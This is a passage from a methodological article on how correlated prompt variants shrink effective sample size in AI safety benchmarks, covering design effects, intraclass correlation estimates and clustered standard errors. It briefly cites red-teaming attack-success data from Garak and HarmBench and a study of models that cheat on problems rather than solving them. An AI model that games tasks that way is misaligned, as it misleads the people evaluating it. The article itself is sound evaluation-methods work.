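The 50 unsafe rates have a variance of 0.0465. Multiplied by the 20 variants, this gives the mean square between scenarios, MSB = 0.931. Within a scenario, the results have a variance of 0.197 if five or 15 variants failed and zero if none did. The average over all 50 scenarios is the mean square within, MSW = 0.063. Some of the spread between scenarios is luck, since 20 variants would not produce exactly the same rate in every scenario even if all scenarios were equally risky. The estimator subtracts that part:

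$$\hat\rho=\frac{MSB-MSW}{MSB+(m-1)MSW}=\frac{0.867}{2.131}=0.41$$

According to *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, this estimator is biased downwards, though only slightly when ρ is high. It can also be negative when the scenarios barely differ.

A mixed model treats each scenario's effect as a random draw and estimates the variance of those draws. It is more flexible than the analysis of variance because it can handle unequal sizes, crossed templates and repeated runs. On the balanced simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the two methods' estimates agreed to three decimals.

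Analysts often fit a logistic mixed model to results scored as safe or unsafe, but the design effect for an unsafe rate needs the correlation between the 0s and 1s, and this model estimates ρ on a different scale. It assumes a continuous tendency behind each answer and reports the correlation between those tendencies. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives the formula, in which the variance within clusters is fixed at π²/3. For clinical events in British diabetes patients, *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found much larger values on this scale than on the scale of proportions. Noonan calculates that when 10% of outcomes are unsafe, a correlation of 0.6 between normally distributed tendencies produces a correlation of 0.32 between the outcomes. With 20 variants,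 using 0.6 instead of 0.32 gives a design effect of 12.4 instead of 7.1.

Any method estimates ρ imprecisely when there are few scenarios. For an estimate of 0.4 from 50 scenarios with 20 variants each, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.5, so the effective size could be between 95 and 149. With ten scenarios, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. Both intervals assume normally distributed results. Model A's uncertainty is probably greater, because half of its failures come from four scenarios.

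Qiu tested this on small pilot studies. When the pilot covered six source questions, the predicted increase in the score's standard deviation was typically between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 to 24 questions, it was between 12% too low and 16% too high. Rutterford and colleagues advise planners who are unsure of ρ to repeat the calculation for a range of values.

The choice of groups also affects the estimate of ρ. Qiu sorted the problems of a mathematics benchmark into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, treated each as a cluster, and got a ρ of 0.40. But when every sample contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties, ordinary intervals worked well without correction. For the same reason, an evaluator whose safety benchmark has a fixed number of scenarios per category of harm should remove the differences between categories before estimating ρ.

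### Why ρ depends on the model and the metric

ρ describes how one model's results vary on one measure, so a benchmark does not have a ρ of its own. A scenario that reliably trips up one model may be harmless to another. Among 129 systems that attempted the same 500 programming tasks, Qiu found values from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90%, with the software project behind each task as the cluster.

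ρ also tends to change with the unsafe rate. *Is the R coefficient of interest in cluster randomized trials* (2020) describes this association as a known problem for yes-or-no outcomes in medical trials. In Noonan's calculation, an underlying correlation of 0.6 gives 0.32 for outcomes with a 10% rate but only 0.18 for outcomes with a 1% rate. The pattern depends on the assumed distribution, so it would be unwise to adjust ρ by formula from a model that fails 40% of the time to one that fails 12% of the time.

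Scoring the same answers differently also changes ρ. On the mathematics templates, Qiu's typical estimate of ρ was 0.74 for the success rate of a single attempt and 0.28 for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. In one of Noonan's experiments, 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents gave about as much information as 217 independent sentences for estimating the median of a score, and 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. The effective size of 116 in the running example therefore applies only to model A's average unsafe rate. A severity rating of the same 1,000 answers would have its own effective size, and so would model B's unsafe rate.

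The design effect for a single model's score does not apply to the difference between two models. When both models answer the same prompts, much of the variation between scenarios cancels out, and *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the design effect to such a comparison would correct it in the wrong direction.

### Numbers that are easy to confuse with it

The effective sample size is usually larger than the number of scenarios, and the two are equal only when ρ = 1 or each scenario has a single variant. They are close in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions per rule. Its design effect is about 40, so the questions on each rule together provide as much information as about 1.1 independent questions. An evaluator needs to know the number of scenarios even when the effective sample size is much larger, because the standard error is itself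 an estimate. The reliability of Model A's standard error depends mainly on the number of scenarios, which is 50, rather than on the effective sample size of 116.

The number of distinct prompts stays at 1,000 as long as no two variants have identical text, no matter how similar the model's answers are.

Statistical software also reports an "effective sample size" for Markov chain sampling, a method of fitting models by drawing a long series of random values, each of which depends on the one before. This is the number of independent draws that would give the same accuracy as the series. Running the sampler longer can raise it without limit, but cannot raise the benchmark's effective sample size above 125. An analyst who fits a Bayesian model to model A's results might see an effective sample size of 4,000 in the output. That figure describes the accuracy of the computation and adds nothing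 to the evidence from the 50 scenarios.

### Why it does not fit an exact interval

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size of 116 into the formula for an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which evaluators often use when failures are rare, because the method is defined for a whole number of independent trials. Model A's results would have to be entered as 13.95 failures in 116.3 trials, which are not counts from an actual experiment.

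The design effect matches only the variance of the score, so rounding would not solve the problem. An exact interval uses the probability of each possible number of failures, which depends on how the risk is spread over the scenarios. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 3%, with ρ = 0.4 and the usual 50 scenarios of 20 variants. If the model fails 42% of the variants in each of about 7% of scenarios and none in the rest, it has a 2.4% chance of finishing the benchmark with no failures. If the scenarios' rates instead follow a beta distribution, a common smooth model for proportions, the chance is 0.1%. The effective size is 116 in both cases, and a binomial formula with 116 trials gives 2.9%.

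The estimate of ρ is least certain when failures are few, and it is undefined (zero divided by zero) when there are none. Kaur recommends methods that model the clustering directly, such as a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own unsafe rate.

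## How strongly variants are correlated in practice

The ρ of 0.4 in the running example is an assumption. Published measurements range from below 0.05 to above 0.9. The most thorough come from mathematics and programming benchmarks. There are few direct measurements on safety benchmarks, and most of those cover repeated runs of one prompt.

### Mathematics templates and software repositories

Qiu measured the error directly by drawing many small evaluations from a large set of results and recording how much their scores varied. The mathematics part uses GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 school-level word problems into 250 templates at three levels of difficulty. Qiu took 20 versions of each template and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answer each version 64 times. The simulated evaluations differed only in the number of templates, and each had 100 problems, 16 answers per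 problem and the same mix of difficulties.

| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

All four designs use the same number of model calls. With ten templates, two evaluations of the same model would often differ by more than ten points. The ordinary interval, which ignores templates, is about 13.5 points wide in every row, so in the last row it excludes the true score about half the time.

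These figures use the ρ of 0.74 mentioned earlier, which describes a problem's success rate over 16 answers. Averaging over 16 answers removes most of the randomness within a problem. With one answer per problem, variance within templates would be higher and ρ lower, so 0.74 is not a suitable estimate for an evaluation that runs each safety prompt once.

Programming tasks from the same source had much less in common. SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on fixing 500 real problems in 12 Python software repositories, and its published results show which tasks each system solved. Qiu grouped the tasks by repository and found a ρ of about 0.04 for a typical system. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave as much information as about 26 random ones. Much of the effect came from some repositories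 having harder tasks. Adjusting for difficulty lowered ρ to about 0.01.

The gap between 0.74 and 0.04 is plausible, since versions of a template need the same reasoning, while tasks from one repository share little more than a code base. Paraphrases of a harmful request are probably closer to the first case, and different scenarios on one topic closer to the second. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the industrial maintenance test, ρ for questions generated from the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91 across 30 models, even higher than in GSM-Symbolic. At 75% accuracy, the correction widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and three leading models within a point of each other can't be separated.

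Even a low ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are very large. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which tests robot-control models under changes to the hardware set-up, has 168,000 episodes built on a small number of tasks. Using tasks rather than episodes as the unit of analysis made the interval for one overall success rate about 12 times as wide. That corresponds to a design effect of about 140, which means the 168,000 episodes give about as much information about that rate as 1,200 independent ones.

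### Predicting the error in advance

Qiu also tested whether an evaluator can predict the loss of precision before running the evaluation. In the mathematics experiment, Qiu estimated ρ from results on 15 of the original word problems and used it to predict the spread for templates from the other 85. As described earlier, the prediction for the ten-template design almost matched the measured spread once it allowed for the limited supply of templates. That result is a median over 20 ways of choosing the 15 problems, and errors in single predictions ranged from −13% to +16%.

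At the hardest level, the 100-template evaluations used 30 of only 40 available templates. A finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the variance between templates by the share not drawn, here 1 − 30/40, or a quarter. On SWE-bench, only ten repositories have at least five tasks. Drawing five tasks from each of eight such repositories gave slightly less spread than drawing 40 tasks at random (a ratio of 0.96). Omitting the correction caused errors of 13–21% on the mathematics problems and 25–35% on the programming tasks.

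A safety evaluator needs the correction when predicting the score on a fixed pool, as Qiu did. A laboratory would do this if it ran part of a known benchmark to save money. A claim about new scenarios has no fixed pool, so the ordinary design effect is the right one. Qiu likewise advises widening an interval by the standard formula's factor of 2.8, not the corrected 3.5, when ten templates come from a larger pool.

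The SWE-bench pilot needed no new runs, because earlier systems' results were already public. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase in spread for the other 119 to within 3%, as long as the design covered at least two repositories, and results from three systems did almost as well. Individual systems differed more. With two repositories, the middle half of systems had increases between 13% and 37%, compared with a prediction of 27%. The mathematics experiment used a single model, so it can't show whether a ρ measured on one model would work for another.

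Qiu's first analysis was flawed because it split the templates into pilot and test sets separately at each level of difficulty. No template was in both sets, but 28 to 37 of the original word problems were, because each had templates at several levels. Splitting by original problem left the main result unchanged. But for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, it lowered the pilot's ρ from 0.42 to 0.28 and made the corrected intervals less reliable. The second pilot also covered fewer original problems, which may explain part of the change. A safety team that estimates ρ on some variants and checks it on others should keep all variants derived from the same scenario in the same set.

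### Intervals from very few sources

The cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole templates from the data, did much better than the ordinary interval on the mathematics problems, though its coverage still fell to 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench, its coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every redraw returns the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width, whereas the ordinary interval still had 83% coverage. A clustered method can therefore do worse than the ordinary interval when there are only one or two clusters, because the data contain almost no information about how much clusters differ.

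Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot and multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the resulting design effect. In the ten-template design, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Confidence interval coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics designs with repeated templates, and to 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository.

The same correction failed for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The closest equivalent in safety testing is a score that counts a prompt as failed if any run is unsafe. Evaluators using this score shouldn't assume that the correction for the average unsafe rate also works for it.

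### A good fit does not identify the cause

A high ρ shows that results differ between groups, but not why. Qiu demonstrates this with MATH-500, the benchmark sorted earlier by subject and difficulty, whose problems have no common templates. When each sample took all its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, the formula predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 3.14, and it grew by a factor of 2.87. Widening the intervals accordingly raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

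There were no shared sources, even though this looks like strong evidence of them. The samples varied because some contained more hard problems than others. With the mix of difficulty held fixed, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time. Qiu calls the formula "an accounting identity", which fits whenever some grouping explains part of the variance.

A safety evaluator could make the same mistake with harm categories. If a model refuses nearly all requests about weapons but complies with many about fraud, grouping the prompts by category gives a sizeable ρ even if every prompt was written independently.

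### Clusters inferred from the text

Some benchmarks don't record which prompts share an origin. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton et al., 2026) proposes inferring these clusters from the prompts' wording. The method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

They first checked whether prompts cluster, using the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. All 15 sets scored above 0.6. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, scored 0.61 to 0.66, and four sets of attacks from the vulnerability scanner Garak scored 0.73 to 0.88. This is weak evidence of dependence, because the test uses no model answers and only compares the prompts with randomly scattered points. Ordinary sentences would hardly be scattered that way even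 if different people wrote them.

The main analysis does use answers. It covers 36 to 64 prompts from each of the four Garak sets, which two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, answered 25 times each. For a set of n prompts, the statistical model works as follows:

1. Draw a number of clusters, S, from a prior distribution centred just above n/2.
2. Merge the prompts with the most similar embeddings until S clusters remain.
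3. Give each cluster k a single attack success rate, $p_k$, which applies to every prompt in it. The rate starts with a uniform prior, and the results of all the cluster's runs update it.
4. Average the rates with equal weight to get the overall score, $\bar p = \frac{1}{S}\sum_k p_k$.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times, and give more weight to the draws whose clusters explain the observed results better.

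Llewellyn and colleagues conclude that the usual approach overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They get this range by equating the effective sample size with the number of inferred clusters, which requires a ρ of 1. Step 3 imposes that value by giving all the prompts in a cluster the same rate. If 64 prompts formed 32 pairs with a ρ of 0.5, the standard formula would give an effective sample size of 43, while counting clusters would give 32.

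Even before the answers are considered, the prior for 64 prompts places about 95% of its probability between 22 and 44 clusters, which implies an overstatement of 1.5 to 2.9 times. Llewellyn and colleagues report that other diffuse priors gave similar results and that only particularly informative ones changed them. A factor of 5.6 is far out in the tail of the prior, so the answers must have moved the estimate there.

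The corrected intervals are harder to defend as a remedy for lost sample size. A smaller effective sample should widen an interval, but all 16 corrected intervals are narrower than the ordinary ones. For Mamba on a Garak set that asks for codes that can disrupt a computer terminal, the ordinary interval is 22% to 40% and the corrected one is 24% to 28%. The statistical model treats the inferred clusters as the full list of topics and pools hundreds of runs to estimate their rates. Its intervals therefore suit claims about these prompts, but they leave out the error from having these clusters instead of others.

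Equal weighting also changes the comparison between models. On the terminal-code prompts, the plain attack success rate is 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The corrected rates are 26% and 24%. With hand-labelled clusters, they are 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. A few large groups of similar prompts evidently account for much of the original gap.

Similar wording helped predict behaviour in these data. When Llewellyn and colleagues held back a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicted their results from the rest, clustering reduced the error by between 4% and 73%, depending on the attack and the model. At the low end, text similarity explained very little.

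Embedding similarity may also mislead on refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a set of about 10,000 prompts, built from 2,000 originals, for finding cases where a model accepts a harmless request but rejects a close paraphrase. Embedding similarity can also miss the connection between variants of the same scenario, since a harmful request in English and the same request in a cipher have dissimilar embeddings. When the designers know which scenario each prompt came from, that record is a better basis for clustering than the text.

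### Repeated runs of one prompt

Runs of the same prompt should agree at least as closely as runs of different variants, so the correlation between repeated runs gives a rough upper limit for ρ between variants. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measured this correlation for language models acting as judges. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, decided whether a response to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, at temperature 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

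On the 150 items with an even split of right and wrong responses, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The calculation treats right and wrong responses separately, because mixing them would make a competent judge look more consistent than it is. Neither model size nor model family explained the differences in ρ. The judges' ratings of item difficulty accounted for at most 35% of the excess variance.

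A statistical model that treated the ten ratings as independent gave 95% intervals for the judges' false acceptance rate, and none of the 42 contained the value calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the judges' total error rate every time, because it treated their consistency as evidence of accuracy. Many safety benchmarks use a language model to mark answers, and asking the same model ten times would do little to correct its mistakes.

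Other tests show how much the correlation between runs depends on the setting. *GYROval* (2026) tests the cultural values that models express, and its runs at temperature 0 were nearly identical. Treating its 6,750 runs per model as independent, instead of as 225 short scenarios with 30 runs each, would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents in whole conversations, where chance affects the results more. Differences between its scenarios accounted for almost none to 31% of the variance, depending on the measure, and the share was highest for task completion.

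### Estimates from safety benchmarks

Published values of ρ for safety tests are rare, and most of the examples below describe repeated results on one prompt or task.

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work and includes safety tasks, reports a ρ of 0.48 between repeated runs of a task in a pilot. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), which studies models that cheat on problems instead of solving them, reports a ρ of 0.26 between attempts at the same problem, on the log-odds scale that logistic mixed models use. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports variances from a logistic mixed model of attack success, which imply a ρ of about 0.5 between results on the same prompt. That ρ would be lower on the scale of plain proportions.

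The agent benchmark of Shang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how strongly variants of a safety scenario are correlated. After filtering, its 1,249 items come from 152 source records. In half of the items the agent can safely do what the user asks, and in the other half it can't. For each of 20 models, the paper reports the difference in unsafe rates between the halves, with an interval that accounts for clustering by source record. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was unsafe on 7.0% of the first half and 26.8% of the second, a difference of 19.8 points with an interval from 14.3 to 25.6. Treating all items as independent would give an interval from about 15.8 to 23.8.

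The variance of that difference is therefore about twice the naive figure, and the factor ranges from 1.6 to 2.4 across the 20 models. Each record supplies about four items to each half, so a factor of 2 corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.3 within a half, and the full range corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.2 to 0.45. These estimates assume that records contribute equally and that results in the two halves are unrelated. The true ρ would be lower if records contributed unequally, and higher if results in the two halves were positively related. Calculating ρ exactly would require the results for individual items.

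These variants change the facts of a situation, which can change how a model behaves. For nine of the models, Shang and colleagues altered scenarios in which the agent had originally acted safely. The agent then acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases when they removed human oversight, and in 14 of 78 when they increased the number of people or things affected. A benchmark made only of paraphrases would probably have a higher ρ.

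| Test | Results that share a cluster | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| *ClawsBench* | Runs of one task | 0.48 |
| *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* | Attempts at one problem | 0.26 (log-odds scale) |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Results on one prompt | About 0.5 (log-odds scale) |
| Shang and colleagues | Variants of one scenario | Roughly 0.2 to 0.45 |

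Pooling the results of several models can hide the correlation within each. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 biology prompts to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. When models vary this much, differences between prompts can make up only a small share of the pooled variance, even if each model consistently refuses the same prompts. They estimate that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, but here too the uncertainty depends heavily on the choice of cluster. The interval runs from 15 to 30 when they cluster by prompt and from 6 to 78 when they cluster by model.

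Kaur assumes a ρ of 0.1 to illustrate the problem in safety benchmarks, but the calculation above suggests this may be too low for variants of one scenario. None of the nine public safety disclosures in Kaur's preliminary review reported how results depend on one another. Publishing a table with the model, scenario, variant and verdict for every run would let others calculate ρ, much as Qiu did for 129 systems using the public SWE-bench files.

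### Dividing a budget between scenarios and variants

The value of ρ for a new safety benchmark is usually unknown, so the table shows how the choice between scenarios and variants changes over the measured range. It starts from the running example of 50 scenarios with 20 variants each. The last column applies the cost formula from the previous section to a scenario that costs 100 times as much as a variant.

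| ρ | Effective sample size | With twice the variants | With twice the scenarios | Best number of variants per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 568 | 781 | 1,136 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 174 | 186 | 348 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 95 | 98 | 190 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 66 | 66 | 131 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 55 | 55 | 110 | 3 |

When ρ is 0.25 or more, doubling the variants per scenario increases the effective sample size by at most 7%, while doubling the number of scenarios doubles it at any ρ.

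The best number of variants varies widely, but a wrong guess usually raises the standard error only slightly. With the same cost ratio, ten variants per scenario give a standard error within about 2% of the best possible for any ρ from 0.25 to 0.9. The increase is large only at ρ = 0.04, where the standard error is 30% above the best possible. A designer who expects the variants to behave like paraphrases can therefore choose about ten without a pilot.

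The cost ratio depends on how many models will take the test, because designers write a scenario once but every model has to answer every variant. Suppose a scenario costs $100 to write, and generating, running and marking a variant costs 10 cents per model. For one model the ratio is 1,000, and with a ρ of 0.5 the best number of variants per scenario is about 32. For a leaderboard of 50 models the ratio is 20, and the best number is four or five. Public benchmarks that many laboratories will run should therefore have more scenarios, and fewer variants of each, than a private test of one model.

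The calculation is simpler when the number of prompts is fixed. Qiu gives the example of a team that can use only 100 mathematics problems and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The predicted standard deviation is 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with ten, so the team needs about 50 templates with two problems each. If it had only 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by about 2%, which is not enough to meet the target.

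A pilot is worth running if many evaluations will use its results. Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one of the evaluations it was meant to plan. Qiu recommends several problems from each of at least 15 sources. A team that tests successive versions of a model can get this information from its earlier runs without a separate pilot, although ρ may shift as the model changes.

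More scenarios help less when the scenarios hardly differ or when the judge is the main source of error. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that adding scenarios always reduced the variance on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. On MindEval, where models conduct therapy sessions, the variance between scenarios was 10 to 100 times smaller, because every scenario applies the same marking criteria to a different client profile. On both tests, the largest problem was that some judges mark more harshly than others, which affects every scenario when a benchmark uses a single judge. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* projects that using fewer of the 141 items and a more varied set of judges would cut the standard error by 9% at the same cost.

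## Clustered standard errors for one score and for a difference

An evaluator who has the individual results can calculate a clustered standard error from them directly, without estimating ρ. Miller writes it as the naive error plus a correction for agreement within clusters:

$$SE_{clustered}^2=SE_{naive}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\neq j}e_{ci}\,e_{cj}$$

Here $n$ is the number of results, and the deviation $e_{ci}$ is the result for variant $i$ of scenario $c$ (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe) minus the unsafe rate $\bar s$. The sums run over every ordered pair of different variants of the same scenario. The product of two deviations is positive when both results are on the same side of $\bar s$ and negative when they are on opposite sides.

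### Three scenarios with four variants each

Suppose a model gives four unsafe answers to 12 prompts, so its unsafe rate is 1/3. An unsafe answer deviates from the average by +0.67 and a safe one by −0.33.

| Scenario | Results | Sum of deviations | Squared deviations | Cross-products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 0.78 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
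| Total | | 0 | 2.67 | 2.00 |

Scenario 1 has 12 ordered pairs. Six pair two unsafe answers and contribute 0.44 each, and six pair an unsafe answer with a safe one and contribute −0.22 each, for a total of 1.33. Scenario 3 also adds 1.33, because pairs of safe answers contribute positive amounts too.

The naive squared standard error is 2.67/144, which gives a standard error of 13.6 points. Including the cross-products raises the squared standard error to 4.67/144 and the standard error to 18.0 points. Squaring each scenario's sum of deviations and adding the squares gives the same 4.67 more quickly.

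Moving the same four unsafe answers around changes the clustered error but not the naive one.

| Unsafe answers in scenarios 1, 2, 3 | Cross-products | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | −2.00 | 6.8 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 13.6 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 18.0 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 8.00 | 27.2 |

In the second row the cross-products cancel, and the clustered error equals the naive one. In the last row every scenario is all safe or all unsafe, so the error is √(1/3 × 2/3 / 3), the same as the naive formula gives for three observations. Miller describes a "sliding scale" between these two cases. The first row's error is below the naive one because the failures are spread more evenly than chance would usually produce. With three scenarios that is probably luck, and it doesn't justify reporting an error half the naive size.

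For model A, whose failures came from 16 of its 50 scenarios, the formula gives 3.02 points. The design effect with ρ = 0.4 gave 3.01.

The formula also needs fewer assumptions than the design effect. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains, for regression models, that results within a cluster may depend on each other in any pattern, provided that different clusters are independent. The formula therefore needs no separate term for repeated runs. If an evaluator runs each of 1,000 prompts five times and clusters the 5,000 results by scenario, the cross-products include the agreement between runs and between variants. Clustering by prompt would account only for the agreement between runs.

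MacKinnon and colleagues describe a check, which economists call a placebo regression, for clusters that are too small. Adapted to a safety benchmark, the check would label half of the scenarios at random, test whether the unsafe rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled halves, and repeat this many times. Because the labels are random, a valid 5% test should show a significant difference about 5% of the time. With a design effect of 8.6, a test using the naive standard error would show one about half the time.

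### How much clustering widened real error bars

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
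| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

If the clusters were equal in size, these ratios would imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests that group questions by passage, yet the correction triples DROP's error bar and barely changes RACE-H's, so the type of benchmark is a poor guide to the size of the correction. MGSM is the closest of the three to a safety benchmark that translates its prompts, and its 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones.

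Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow, and advises authors to report the number of clusters beside the number of questions. This takes one extra column and lets readers see when a large number of prompts comes from only a few scenarios.

### When there are few scenarios

The clustered formula measures deviations from the observed average, which is calculated from the same results. Taken together, results lie closer to their own average than to the true rate, so the formula tends to underestimate the variance. With $S$ scenarios of equal size, its average value is $(S-1)/S$ of the true variance, which is 2% too low with 50 scenarios and a third too low with three.

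The multiplier of 1.96 is also a problem because it assumes that the standard error is known exactly. A standard error estimated from a few scenarios is sometimes far too small by chance, and Student's t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier. The size of the multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimated standard error. With equal clusters, there are $S-1$ degrees of freedom. Software that uses the number of prompts minus one would give model A 999 degrees of freedom instead of 49.

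The last column of this table combines the two problems. It assumes equal clusters and normally distributed scenario rates.

| Scenarios | Average variance estimate, as a share of the truth | Correct multiplier | Correct interval width, compared with the uncorrected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 4.30 | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 80% | 2.78 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 95% | 2.09 | 1.1 times |
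| 50 | 98% | 2.01 | 1.04 times |

In the 12-prompt example, the corrected standard error is 22 points and the interval is 33% ± 95 points, so the three scenarios provide almost no information about the rate on new scenarios.

Multiplying the variance by $S/(S-1)$ removes the bias when the scenarios have equal numbers of results. When the numbers differ, a scenario with many results pulls the average towards itself and so hides more of its own deviation. In 2002 Bell and McCaffrey proposed a correction, now known as CR2, that adjusts each cluster separately. The analyst assumes a simple "working model" of how the results are correlated, and the method rescales the deviations so that the variance estimate would be exactly unbiased if that model were true. For a plain average, with a working model in which results are uncorrelated, it reduces to

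$$SE_{CR2}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\frac{r_c^2}{1-n_c/n}$$

where $r_c$ is a scenario's sum of deviations and $n_c$ its number of results. A scenario that supplies 1% of the prompts gets a 1% increase, and one that supplies half of them has its contribution doubled.

The working model used here for CR2 assumes no correlation. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) reports that CR2 did better than the other adjustments in small-sample simulations even when the working model was wrong, and that the model matters less as clusters are added. The earlier benchmark, with ten scenarios of 60 variants and 40 scenarios of ten, supports this. With ρ = 0.4, the plain formula underestimates the variance by 7% on average, the $S/(S-1)$ correction by 5%, and CR2 by less than 2%.

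Pustejovsky and Tipton also extended CR2 to regressions with many fixed effects, where the original calculation fails, and to tests of several hypotheses at once. An evaluator needs these extensions to fit a regression with a separate term for every scenario, but not to compute an average.

Unequal sizes also affect the multiplier. Bell and McCaffrey set the degrees of freedom to twice the squared mean of the variance estimate, divided by the estimate's variance, a method named after Satterthwaite. An estimate that is more variable relative to its mean therefore has fewer degrees of freedom. The unequal benchmark has 50 scenarios, but this method gives it 24 degrees of freedom with the uncorrelated working model and 12 with one that sets ρ to 0.4. Pustejovsky and Tipton report that tests based on this method rarely exceed their intended error rate when it gives more than four or five degrees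 of freedom.

Giving every scenario equal weight avoids most of this problem. The evaluator averages within each scenario and treats the 50 averages as 50 observations, with an ordinary standard error and t interval. In the unequal benchmark, equal weighting brings the degrees of freedom back to almost 49, but it changes what the score estimates, as in the earlier choice between 20% and 10%.

*The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a test of whether language models share human illusions about time. The test has 6,684 items made from 115 templates. The paper clusters standard errors by template and uses a Student-t adjustment for illusions with few templates.

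*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested Miller's clustered standard error on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. At the smaller sizes, its intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. Only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate had correct coverage at every size.

The comparison is weaker evidence against clustered standard errors than it looks. Bowyer and colleagues used the normal multiplier without CR2 or a t distribution, so their result doesn't show how a corrected interval would perform. Their Bayesian model also had an advantage because its assumptions matched the process that generated the data. When they changed that process, the model's coverage was usually still at least as good as that of the standard intervals. An evaluator with ten scenarios would do well to calculate both a corrected clustered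 interval and a Bayesian one, and to worry if they disagree.

*Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) proposes a new estimator whose remaining bias shrinks with the square of the number of clusters, but it too needs enough clusters. As Qiu points out, CR2 still relies on the clusters in the sample, so it can't provide information about kinds of scenario missing from it.

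### Why no number of clusters is safe

MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed threshold for the number of clusters needed, including the 50 or 42 that textbooks and software guides sometimes suggest. The usual clustered standard error with a t distribution is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases, but fails with 200 or more in unfavourable ones.

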